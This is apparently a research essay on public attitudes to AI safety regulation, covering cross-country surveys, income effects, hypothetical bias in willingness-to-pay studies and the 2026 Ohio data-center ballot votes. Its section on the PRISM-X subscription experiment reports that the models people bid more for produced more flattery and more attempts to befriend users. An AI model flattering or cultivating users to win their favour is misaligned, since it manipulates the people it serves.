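Both surveys provide little evidence of how people view the most powerful models. Participants in Gallup's interviews mostly understood "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Their feelings about AI may predict support for a law on companion chatbots better than support for testing a model that could help make a biological weapon.

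### Trust and acceptance

Other international surveys find the same divide in trust. The accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. People in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more willing to accept its use, according to *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025). In a chart in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), India and Nigeria rank highest for both trust in AI and deliberate use of it at work. Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia are low on both.

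The same report charts how far people in more than 30 countries agree with statements about understanding, trust, excitement and nervousness. People in Indonesia and China agree with the optimistic statements unusually often. Japan has some of the lowest agreement across the statements, which may reflect how people there tend to answer surveys as much as dislike of AI.

People who trust AI might be expected to want fewer safety rules, but high use of AI doesn't show that people trust it or think it is safe enough. Ipsos (2026) found in a survey that a strong majority of people around the world, including two in three people under 35, don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway.

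### Does awareness explain the difference?

People in rich countries have heard more about AI, which could be why they worry more. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

Awareness of AI helps explain the forecasts about jobs. In about half the countries Pew surveyed in 2026, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect job losses, while people who had heard less were generally more likely to be unsure. As awareness spreads in poorer countries, some people who are now unsure may come to expect losses too.

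In many countries, the people who have heard most about AI are less concerned about it, so awareness of AI doesn't explain general concern. Among Germans who had heard a lot, 26% were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of other Germans. The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in South Korea in 2025, where 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

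The share of people who have heard a lot about AI is 50% in Pew's high-income group of countries and 27% in its other group. If the German difference of 15 points held everywhere, that gap would make concern 3 or 4 points lower in the high-income group. Concern is in fact 9 points higher there, so something else must more than offset the effect of awareness.

Differences in AI use also don't fully explain the differences between countries. In the United States, 68% of daily users told Gallup they were worried, compared with 80% of those who used AI less often and 74% of those who had never used it. If every American used AI daily and answered as today's daily users do, 68% would still be worried, a high share compared with most of the world.

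What people hear about AI may matter more than how much they hear. Gault (2026) points out in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Americans have spent months hearing from company insiders that AI could end human life. Husan Chahal, a researcher at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many Asian governments have presented AI mainly as a way to develop the economy. A survey question about how much people have heard doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of news.

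### Expected gains and exposure to job loss

If people in poorer countries expect more from AI, they have a reason to put innovation first. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this for China and India, which have large AI industries and are at earlier stages of development than the rich countries in the study. Their data give this some support, since Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity for society, and people who saw it that way cared less about putting safety first.

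However, Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all seven countries for that last comparison. The people who saw AI as an opportunity therefore included more Chinese respondents, and part of the apparent effect of optimism may come from living in China.

Expected gains also explain the exceptions better than income does. Singaporeans are rich but expect AI to help them, and they are much less worried than Americans. People in Malawi are poor but may have little reason to expect gains from a technology that only 3% of them have used. But hope and worry are partly the same attitude, so this explanation is incomplete without an account of why people expect good things from AI.

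Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam, told Cave that Vietnamese workers are still cheap enough to compete with AI agents, so people there are mostly excited about AI. In Singapore, where labour costs more, Lim thinks concern is growing, although he attributes this to news of AI agents going rogue. Richer countries also have more office workers whose tasks AI can do, which would explain why expected job losses rise with GDP per person.

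Fear for jobs doesn't seem to drive the preference for safety. If it did, that preference should be strongest for AI in the workplace, but Lundgren and Tallberg found an effect of 12.1 points there, compared with 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. Occupation also made no significant difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. And South Koreans expect heavy job losses but remain fairly relaxed about AI.

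### Trust in the regulator

People might want fewer rules where they don't trust the government to enforce them well. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share who did was 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, but 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece.

People's trust in their country to regulate AI has no simple relationship to its income. In a survey of 12 places, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their country to regulate AI. In Colombia and Peru, which are richer than either, roughly four in ten or fewer did. The share was about as low in Chile, a high-income country.

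It is also unclear whether trust in government should raise or lower demand for regulation. A person who trusts the government may welcome a new regulator, or may assume that officials already have the problem under control. India has the highest trust of any country in Pew's 2025 survey, but the lowest agreement that AI needs regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's. The samples aren't equivalent, since Pew interviewed Indians face to face while Lundgren and Tallberg used an online panel in which 58% of the Indian members were highly educated. Still, India's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that trust in government increases demand for regulation.

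Comparisons between individuals suggest that trust affects who people want to make the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and agreement that AI needs regulation, but people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for rules made by governments rather than firms. This may help explain why people in Brazil and South Africa prefer safety to innovation but show no preference for government authority. Lundgren and Tallberg cite research showing that people turn to other organisations where the state is less able to govern complex technologies.

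Trust in foreign regulators matters for common international rules. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the US and 27% for China. Across the 12 mostly middle-income places surveyed in 2026, China was the most trusted at 43%, followed by the US (35%) and the EU (34%). An agreement modelled on European law might therefore be less popular in poorer countries than the same rules with Chinese backing, even if people everywhere wanted equally safe AI.

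### Democracy and the West

Most rich countries are also Western democracies. Two studies have tried to separate these characteristics, but they measured positive attitudes to AI rather than demand for regulation.

Howell (2025), in *WEIRD?*, related answers to a 2023 survey of 31 countries to measures of how Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) each country was. Psychologists use the acronym to warn that people in such societies may be unusual. People in countries with more education and higher average incomes were less likely to say they understood AI, trusted it or expected it to change their lives. Positive views of AI were also less common in Western countries and those with more developed democratic institutions, whether Howell analyzed these characteristics alone or with the others.

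Howell offers several explanations. Where officials are corrupt or inconsistent, people may prefer an algorithm's decision to an official's. In Western democracies, people may be used to relying on public institutions to make dealings with strangers safe, and so look to the government for assurance about a new technology. Howell also suggests that regulation could reassure people in these countries whether or not it makes AI safer.

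Kiss and Rosa-García used the 47 countries in KPMG's survey and a democracy index that runs from 0 to 10. A one-point higher democracy score went with 0.13 points less acceptance of AI, but only 0.05 points less after they controlled for GDP per person, age, sex, education and knowledge of AI. With those controls, a country five points more democratic would score about a quarter of a point lower on acceptance. The difference remained statistically significant for acceptance and for whether people thought AI trustworthy, but not for their own trust in it.

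The result held when Kiss and Rosa-García dropped China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, when they used two other democracy indices, and when they replaced the 2024 scores with scores from 2017, before the AI boom. Controlling for democracy also reduced the gap in acceptance and trust between emerging and advanced economies by 35 to 40%, and adding the other controls left it small or statistically insignificant.

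Controlling for AI knowledge could remove real differences in enthusiasm between countries, because people who like AI are more likely to take a course in it and to feel confident using it. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise AI in a survey if their government promotes it heavily and punishes dissent.

Lundgren and Tallberg use a standard classification of political regimes, and the preference for safety in their seven countries falls in the same order, which fits the democratic explanation. It is 14 to 22 points in the four liberal democracies, 9 in Brazil (an electoral democracy), 3 in India (classified as an electoral autocracy) and 1 in China (a closed autocracy). National income fits almost as well. The most informative pair is South Africa and China, which are in the same World Bank income group but differ by 13 points. That counts against income as the whole explanation,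 though the two countries also differ in the size of their AI industries and in many other ways.

### What a few dozen countries can separate

Comparing countries works well for ruling out simple explanations. Singapore, Israel and South Korea are rich but show little worry about AI on at least one measure, so wealth doesn't always bring worry. It is much harder to tell how much each of several overlapping explanations contributes.

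Suppose a researcher wants to separate the effects of income and democracy, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 across countries. The overlap makes the uncertainty around each estimated effect larger by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.67

Restoring the lost precision would take about 130 countries instead of 47, or 2.8 times as many. Controlling for more characteristics that correlate with income would reduce precision further. Kiss and Rosa-García's fullest model has 11 explanatory variables, or about four countries per variable. They warn that the number of countries limits how many controls they can use.

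Neighbouring or similar countries also provide less information than the same number of unrelated countries would. Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share a language and much of their news. If one alarming story raises worry in all five, a regression that treats them as five separate cases will understate the uncertainty about what rich countries have in common.

Interview methods also vary with income. In Pew's 2025 survey, people in 15 high-income countries answered by phone or online, while people in nine middle-income countries and Israel answered in person. If people are more polite about their government when they speak to an interviewer in person, the survey will overstate trust in regulators in poorer countries. Trust was also high in Israel, a high-income country, but one country is not enough to show that the interview method affects answers.

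Egypt and Palestine were the only places besides the United States where Gallup found that negative feelings about AI were more common than positive ones. Diego-Rosell told Gault that stress and worry about life in general may have influenced people's answers in Egypt and Palestine, but that Gallup's data can't show by how much.

Gallup plans to publish results from all 140 countries in January 2027, according to Crónica. The full results should make it easier to separate income from region and democracy, because they will include more countries that are rich but not Western, or democratic but poor. But the survey covers awareness, use, trust, emotions and expected effects, so it will be more useful for explaining differences in worry than differences in demand for regulation.

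To understand demand, it would be more useful to repeat Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment in a few well-chosen countries. Singapore is rich but isn't a liberal democracy, South Korea is rich and democratic but not Western, and Ghana is democratic but much poorer than either. If Singaporeans chose safety as often as Britons do and Ghanaians chose it as rarely as Indians do, income would look like the better explanation. The opposite result would make democracy look like the better explanation.

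## How richer and poorer people in the same country differ

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people with higher incomes agreed more strongly than others in the same country that AI requires regulation. But the survey also suggests that highly educated, well-paid professionals and managers care less than other people about putting safety ahead of innovation. Neither result is about willingness to pay.

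### Agreement rises with income

Compared with low earners, middle earners scored 0.39 points higher and high earners scored 0.62 points higher on a 7-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation. The gap between high and low earners is about as large as the gap between people who see AI as a risk and people who see it as an opportunity (0.63).

Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated the odds that a person agreed at all, meaning a score of 5 or more. These odds were about 2.6 times as high for high earners as for otherwise similar low earners. If 70% of the low earners agreed, about 86% of the high earners would.

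The model compares people in the same country and age group, with the same gender, education and type of job. It also holds constant how risky they think AI is, what they know about it, their ideology, and their trust in government and technology firms.

Holding education constant makes sense for estimating the effect of income itself. But richer people are usually better educated too, and high education adds another 0.66 points, so a well-paid graduate would score about 1.3 points above a low earner with little schooling. Holding knowledge constant is more debatable. If higher income leads people to learn about AI, and learning about it makes them want rules, that part of income's effect appears in the model as an effect of knowledge.

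The measure of income is rough. Respondents gave their own yearly income before tax, so someone with no job and a high-earning spouse counts as a low earner. The income brackets were adapted to each country, but 48% of the Indian sample still counted as high earners, compared with 13% of the German sample.

Lundgren and Tallberg registered their main hypotheses in advance, but not this analysis or their comparison of elites with other people. Unplanned results depend more on choices researchers make after seeing the data, such as how to define an "elite". The estimates are precise enough that chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

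### Do elites care less about safety?

Lundgren and Tallberg defined elites as people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. They compared 1,632 such people with 6,446 who had none of the three, leaving out the 43% of respondents in between. Aiming at safety instead of innovation made a proposal more likely to be chosen, but the increase was 8.5 percentage points smaller among elites than among the comparison group. That is a large difference, given an average increase of 12.5 points across the whole sample.

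The difference cannot be attributed to income, because the two groups also differ in education, occupation and nationality. Lundgren and Tallberg report no adjustment for country in this comparison, and the table shows why such an adjustment matters.

| Country | High income | Highly educated | Effect of aiming at safety (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 14% | 43% | 22.2 |
| Germany | 13% | 25% | 21.0 |
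| United States | 13% | 41% | 16.8 |
| South Africa | 25% | 22% | 14.2 |
| Brazil | 28% | 33% | 9.3 |
| India | 48% | 58% | 3.0 |
| China | 35% | 46% | 1.3 |

India and China have the most high earners and the most highly educated respondents, so they probably supply a large share of the elites. They are also the countries where safety made the least difference to people's choices.

Even if elites and non-elites in each country had identical preferences, the sample's make-up implies that the average effect of safety would be about 8 or 9 points among elites and 13 or 14 among non-elites because of where they live, a gap of roughly 4 to 7 points. This calculation is rough, since it ignores occupation and relies on a guess about how often high income and high education go together, but it suggests that nationality accounts for at least half of the 8.5-point gap. The remaining 2 to 4 points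 may be a real difference between people in the same country.

Elites also preferred rules made by governments over rules made by technology firms, by 8.6 points more than non-elites did. By the same calculation, nationality explains at most about 2 points of this difference, because Chinese respondents strongly preferred governments but Indian respondents barely did.

Demand for AI safety regulation involves both preferences, and the differences between elites and other people in these preferences almost exactly cancel out. Elites therefore seem to want public safety rules about as much as others do, and perhaps somewhat more after accounting for nationality.

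### Poorer people worry more

The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that people with lower household incomes and less education are more likely to be concerned about AI. But concern is higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, so the extra concern in rich countries probably doesn't come from their richest residents.

A British survey found the same pattern for particular uses of AI. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, asked about eight uses, and people with low incomes were more concerned about all of them and saw fewer benefits. Some of these uses, such as deciding who is eligible for welfare, mainly affect poorer people. But people with low incomes were also more concerned about driverless cars and about AI that looks for cancer in scans, so fear of being judged by a machine can't fully explain the pattern. People with higher incomes still viewed every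 use more positively after Sippy and colleagues controlled for age, education, ethnicity, digital skills and political views.

In many middle-income countries, people with higher household incomes are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country. The Pew Research Center attributes much of this difference to poorer people more often being unsure. In about a third of the countries it surveyed, people with more education and higher incomes were also more likely to expect AI to increase inequality.

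Worry about AI can't explain why high earners agree more than poorer people that it needs regulation. People who see AI as a risk do agree more, but poorer people worry more, so worry should raise agreement among them.

### What might explain the agreement

Richer people had heard more about AI in nearly every country that the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed. In Spain, 50% of people with higher incomes had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 25% of those with lower incomes. The figures in the Philippines were similar (53% and 26%).

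People who know more about AI are more supportive of regulation, but the effect looks too small to explain the income gap. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions about AI, and people who answered all of them correctly scored 0.26 points higher on agreement. Even if the share of people with perfect scores were 40 percentage points higher among high earners than among low earners, that would raise the high earners' average by only 0.1 points. The 0.62-point gap was also estimated after controlling for quiz results. Three questions are a crude test, though, so some of the gap may still reflect knowledge that the quiz missed.

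Knowledge may matter more when people feel that their jobs are under threat. In an experiment reported in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave people information about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. They expected this to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of job was described. The information had only a modest effect on average, but a strong one on people who knew more about technology. Yet in the seven-country survey, professionals and managers were no more likely than otherwise similar people to agree that AI needs regulation, which counts against self-interest as the main reason for the income gap.

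Some of the gap may come from people who have no opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg's scale had no "don't know" option, so people without a view may have chosen the midpoint, 4. If everyone else averaged 5.7 regardless of income, this would explain the full 0.62-point gap only if the share with no opinion were 36 percentage points higher among low earners than high earners, which seems too large a difference. When the Pew Research Center asked about AI and jobs, the share who were unsure was 12 points higher in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. A 12-point difference between low and high earners would explain only 0.2 points of the gap. Poorer people also more often agree with whatever statement they are shown, which probably narrows the measured gap.

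The benefits that elites expect from AI could explain why they give safety less priority, but not why they agree more that AI needs regulation. Higher earners see more benefits in AI, so they have more to lose from rules that slow it down. In all three areas the experiment covered, people who expected AI to harm them personally put more weight on safety.

Richer and poorer people may have different kinds of regulation in mind when they agree that "AI requires regulation". A bank manager may want clear rules so that her bank can use AI without being sued, while a warehouse worker may want AI kept out of the warehouse. If the statement were "the law should strictly limit the use of AI", the worker might agree more than the manager, and the income gap in agreement could shrink or reverse.

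Confidence in public authority might also explain the income gap, since elites prefer rules made by governments. But people who trust their government aren't significantly more likely to agree that AI needs regulation, and the 0.62-point gap remains after controlling for trust. Trust in the current government may be the wrong thing to measure. A doctor can distrust the politicians in office and still expect a public regulator to do a better job than the companies it oversees. Researchers could test whether people who choose government rules in the experiment also agree more strongly that AI needs regulation, and whether that preference explains the income gap.

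### Other surveys give income a smaller role

In a German telephone survey in June 2023, 1,506 people said whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend directly on which others. Income was one of the variables, but the strong influences on support they single out are political alignment and whether people thought the planned EU rules were adequate.

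This is only weak evidence against an effect of income. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish mild supporters from strong ones, and the sample was about a tenth the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's. Asking whether the EU rules are strict enough is also nearly the same as asking whether AI needs legal requirements, so it isn't surprising that one answer predicts the other better than income does.

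In Britain, Sippy and colleagues found equally high support for AI regulation on the left and the right. They suggest that income and digital skills may influence attitudes to regulation more than politics does. The difference from Germany might reflect the countries' politics or just the questions asked.

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, uses a much larger survey to study support for international AI rules. It covered 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the UK and the US in mid-2024. Respondents compared proposed agreements that varied in how many countries took part, who led them, how they would be enforced and which AI risks they covered. The researchers then calculated the share of people in each group, including low, middle and high earners, who supported at least four of the six proposals they saw.

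The study's conclusions mention somewhat higher support among young people and the highly educated, but no difference by income. The results are in a set of conference slides, and no published version seems to have appeared. Supporting most of the proposed agreements is a loose measure of demand for safety regulation, because some of them had no enforcement.

Education is linked to higher support in both the six-country and the seven-country survey, while income has a clear effect only in the seven-country one. Since well-educated people tend to earn more, an effect of education could easily be mistaken for an effect of income in surveys that report support by income without controlling for education.

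### Why there is no income elasticity yet

None of these results is an income elasticity of demand. An elasticity compares percentage changes, and a percentage change in a 7-point score is meaningless because the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. If a low earner scored 5.0 and a high earner with three times the income scored 5.62, treating the scores as quantities would give an elasticity of 0.11. Numbering the same seven answers from 0 to 6 would give 0.13, and numbering them from −3 to 3 would give 0.44.

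The proposals in the choice between safety and innovation had no price, so the answers don't show how much people would pay for safety. Elites might care less about safety than other people do and still be willing to pay more for it, because they have more money.

To estimate an elasticity, researchers would need to know what people would pay and what they earn. With a survey that puts a randomly chosen price on an AI safety law, they could fit

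log(willingness to pay) = a + b × log(income)

where b is the income elasticity.

The survey would have to offer prices that suit both rich and poor respondents. If the highest price is $40 a month, someone who would pay $400 looks the same as someone who would pay $41, and the survey will understate how fast willingness to pay rises with income. The lowest price has to be small enough for poor households to consider. People who would pay nothing need separate treatment in any analysis that uses logarithms, because zero has no logarithm and dropping these people would overstate what the poor would pay.

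Researchers should also ask for household income as an amount of money rather than sort people into three groups, and they should report the elasticity both with and without controls for knowledge and perceived risk. The estimate without controls shows how demand differs between rich and poor people as they are, which a government needs to know to predict who will accept a costly rule.

Existing data could at least show whether cost reduces support more among poorer people. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and alternatives to government rules in the same six countries in 2024. In most policy areas, the cost argument reduced support the most. Comparing how low and high earners reacted to it would be easy, but wouldn't yield an elasticity because the argument didn't say what each household would pay. A much larger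 drop among low earners would still suggest that their support depends more on someone else paying.

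## Whether people act on what they say

People often say they would pay about twice what they actually pay for something. Surveys measure which features of a choice matter to people more reliably than how much they would spend. Neither finding comes from studies of AI safety regulation, which nobody can buy. The closest evidence on AI comes from small experiments with real money and from votes on data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on.

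### How much people overstate

Penn and Hu's *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) pooled 131 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. The stated amounts were almost double the real ones on average, according to Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing* (2018). Another meta-analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, draws on 87 studies and also finds that stated amounts exceed real ones by a factor of two.

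*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) found that the amounts people said they would pay were on average 2.6 times what they actually paid. A few extreme cases raised that average, and the median ratio was only 1.35. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found a smaller gap of 21% for ordinary consumer goods.

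An AI safety law is much less familiar than a consumer good, and it protects people who don't pay for it. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that people overstate what they would pay by more for public goods. A survey asking people what they would pay for an AI safety law would therefore probably overstate demand by more than 21%, but there are no real payments to compare the answers with.

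The meta-analyses have conflicting findings on conjoint experiments. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, mainly conjoint, overstate willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions do. Penn and Hu, who also covered public goods, found that choice experiments reduce the overstatement.

Researchers can shrink the gap between stated and real payments. According to Crane, in the studies Penn and Hu reviewed, warning people that respondents tend to exaggerate cut the gap by 41%, stressing that honest answers matter cut it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were of their answers cut it by 99%. But Hu cautions that the real payments also took place in experiments, where people may spend more freely than in a shop.

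When comparing rich and poor people, the size of the bias matters less than whether it changes with income. If everyone states twice what they would really pay, the ratio between rich and poor stays the same, and so does the income elasticity. But Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grew with the stated amount. They predict almost no overstatement at a stated $10, and overstatement by a factor of two at $32.50.

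Suppose a household with a monthly income of $2,000 says it would pay $10 for an AI safety law, and one with $6,000 says it would pay $32.50. Those answers imply an average income elasticity of about 1.1, which would make safety a luxury good. If they would actually pay $10 and $16.25, the elasticity is about 0.4.

Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that a tight budget limits what people pay but not what they say they would pay, so poor households' answers could instead be the most inflated. Murphy and colleagues compared studies of different goods, not people with different incomes, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

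### Survey choices and Swiss votes

Until 2003, some Swiss towns voted by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote, residents received a leaflet with details such as the applicant's age, origin and education. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes to test whether conjoint experiments predict what people do. In 2014 they asked 1,979 people from the same towns to judge invented applicants described in the same terms.

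In the real votes, applicants' country of origin mattered most. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey reproduced this gap almost exactly when respondents saw two applicants side by side and could accept or reject each. Across all 21 effects tested, estimates from that version differed from those in the real votes by 2 percentage points on average.

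The same version badly underestimated how many applicants would fail, implying that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants when they had rejected 37%. More than half of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, which may partly explain the difference.

These results give some support to Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that a regulation's aim of safety sways people more in rich countries than in middle-income ones. They give less support to estimates of how many people would vote for a particular law. Lundgren and Tallberg also used forced choices, which were less accurate in Switzerland, with errors averaging 4 points and reaching 21. The difference between the two groups of countries is about 13 points, which is well above the average error but below the largest.

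A survey's accuracy also depends on who answers it. When Hainmueller and colleagues ran the forced-choice version on students and staff of a university in Zurich, the results showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslavian applicants, and the estimate of one effect was off by 28 points. Online panels in countries such as India may have a similar problem, because their respondents are far better educated than most of the population.

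The Swiss test also has nothing to say about willingness to pay, because accepting or rejecting an applicant cost the voters no money.

### Why shopping reveals little about laws

Suppose 10 million people in a country subscribe to an AI service that exposes each of them to a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of dying in an AI accident. That chance would halve if every subscriber used a more thoroughly tested version, which costs $24 more a year.

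Ana, a well-paid subscriber, would pay $50 a year to halve her risk. But if she alone switches to the tested version, her risk falls by only a ten-millionth as much, which is worth $0.000005 to her, so she keeps the cheaper version. She votes yes in a referendum to make the tested version compulsory, because she would then get $50 worth of safety for $24.

Ben earns less and would give up only $10 to halve his risk. He also keeps the cheaper version, but he votes no. Neither of them spent anything on safety, so a researcher who relied on sales records would conclude that income makes no difference. The researcher would need the votes to see that Ana wants the law at that price and Ben doesn't.

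Someone who did buy the tested version might be unusually generous rather than unusually worried. If all 10 million subscribers valued the lower risk as Ana does, her switch would be worth $50 in total, but each person's share would be too small to notice. She would buy it if she cared about each of the others as much as herself. So what people voluntarily pay for shared safety partly measures their concern for strangers.

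Purchases are more informative when the danger falls mainly on the buyer, and the experiments with real money have mostly involved goods of this kind.

### Bidding for protection from a data leak

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) let 610 people bid real money for a label guaranteeing that an AI system wouldn't leak their data. Participants earned coins, worth 2 cents each, in a simulated online shop. They could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or share personal data with an AI and get a personalised basket worth 35. If the data leaked, a pricing algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

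They then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. A computer drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much got the label and paid that price, and everyone else paid nothing. Under this procedure, named after the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, people do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them. Someone who values the label at 12 coins but bids 20 might have to pay 18 for it. If she bids 5, she might miss the chance to buy it for 8.

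People who cared only about the payoff had no reason to bid more than 15 coins, because paying more for the label would leave them worse off than taking the standard basket. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 on average, and people who hadn't bid 13.6. With a 30% risk of a leak, the expected loss was 9 coins, so those who had used the AI bid nearly twice that amount.

Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for transparency, but I'd-pay-anything enthusiasm for privacy is not the only explanation.

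About a third of participants faced a random surcharge instead of a leak, and they bid about as much to avoid it. So the bids seem to reflect a dislike of uncertain costs more than a wish for privacy. Confusion may also have affected the bids, since people who bid at random between 0 and 30 would average 15.

The choice of basket is better evidence that people act on privacy concerns. When participants knew the risk was 30%, about half used the AI, whether the risk was a data leak or a surcharge. When the odds were vague, 56% used it if the risk was a surcharge, but only 34% if it was a leak of sensitive data such as their age and income. Many of those who refused gave up money, because the personalised basket was worth about 6 coins more on average if the risk was in the middle of the range.

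The odds of a serious AI accident are even vaguer, so people might be similarly cautious about it. But a leak in this experiment harmed only the person who had shared the data, and that person could avoid it by refusing. An AI-run attack on a power grid would harm many people, and they could not avoid it by opting out.

### Paying for AI subscriptions and human designers

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same bidding procedure to compare chatbots. After talking to four AI models, 530 people in 52 countries stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from $0 to $10. They bid 43 cents a week more for a model trained on their own past preferences than for a standard one. The bids were hypothetical, so participants lost no money by exaggerating.

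A similar study could offer people two otherwise identical models, one tested by outside experts and one not. The difference in bids would measure how much people in each country value testing for its benefit to themselves, but not for its benefit to others. The $10 ceiling would need adjusting, because $10 a week is trivial for some people and a large part of the budget for others.

The models that people bid more for in *PRISM-X* produced more flattery and more attempts to befriend users. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits may do harm in the long run. People's behavior also matched their opinions poorly. They gave the most attention to the model they preferred only about 30 to 39% of the time, when chance alone would give 25%.

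Many people tell pollsters they fear AI will take jobs, but this fear doesn't necessarily affect what they buy. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, October 2026) describes a market for computer games with 1,025 participants in the United States. Buyers bid up to $1 to play a new game for at least a minute instead of a basic one. An AI had designed some of the games alone, and people working with an AI had designed the others.

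Buyers who didn't know which games were the AI's and which were the human designer's bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's. Buyers who did know bid 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference either.

This experiment is further from AI safety than the privacy experiment, because none of the games could hurt anyone. The sums were small, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that buyers might care more about designers they knew. A buyer can also sensibly choose the better game and still want a law to protect designers' jobs, since her 40 cents won't save anyone's job.

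### What might move people to act

Signing a petition or writing to a legislator is closer to demanding regulation than buying a product is. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take actions like these. They tested 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

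Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth.

Nobody in the test signed or wrote anything, so it measured only what people said about taking action. It also only ranked the six themes, and the order could be the same whether all of them would lead many people to act or none would. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. They ran the test in October 2025, almost a year before an Anthropic employee's resignation and warning put loss of control in the news, so the extinction messages might do better now.

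Even concern about jobs, the winning theme, may not lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a political remedy. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Searching online is a form of behavior, though it takes little effort. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after prominent warnings from experts. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searching for "AI regulation" doesn't mean supporting it, but the timing fits the idea that concrete harms prompt people to think about rules.

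The people most worried about AI may not be the most likely to act. In a survey of the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Poland, Trippenbach and colleagues found more concern about AI's negative effects among people with lower incomes. But one of the groups they identified as most likely to take civic action was highly educated and used AI avidly. If this pattern holds generally, petitions and protests will understate concern among poorer people, who may have less time for politics or less faith that it works.

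Donations would be a stricter test than messages. Researchers can enter respondents in a draw for $100 and ask them to decide beforehand how much of the prize to give to a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Everyone divides the same sum, so poorer respondents can afford to give as much as richer ones, although $100 means more to them. Respondents who choose to give $20 give up money they could have kept if they won, but those who give nothing may still want the laws, for the same reason that Ana keeps the cheaper subscription.

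Leaving an AI company's service after a scandal is harder to interpret. A customer who moves to a rival may be protecting her own data or punishing the company. If she thinks the rival is safe enough, she may see less need for a law than a customer who stays.

### The November 2026 elections

American voters had a chance to act on their views of AI in November 2026, mostly through 47 local measures on data centers. They chose the restrictive side in 44 and the other side in one, and two were still undecided when WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* appeared. Ohio had 21 of the measures, including 11 bans that passed with an average of about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*.

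Getting a measure onto the ballot takes more effort than answering a pollster. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, campaigners needed 212 valid signatures, but officials accepted only 192 of the 301 they submitted. With hours left before the deadline, they collected another 50 and qualified with 17 to spare, according to one campaigner's account in Common Dreams, *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. A successful petition shows that a few people care a great deal, while the vote that follows shows how many agree with them but not how strongly.

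These votes show opposition to data centers but little about people's views on AI safety. Ohioans objected to rising electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secretive planning, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A town that bans data centers doesn't make any AI model safer, since the owner can build elsewhere. Angela Huffman, one of the Upper Sandusky campaigners, says she doesn't oppose AI.

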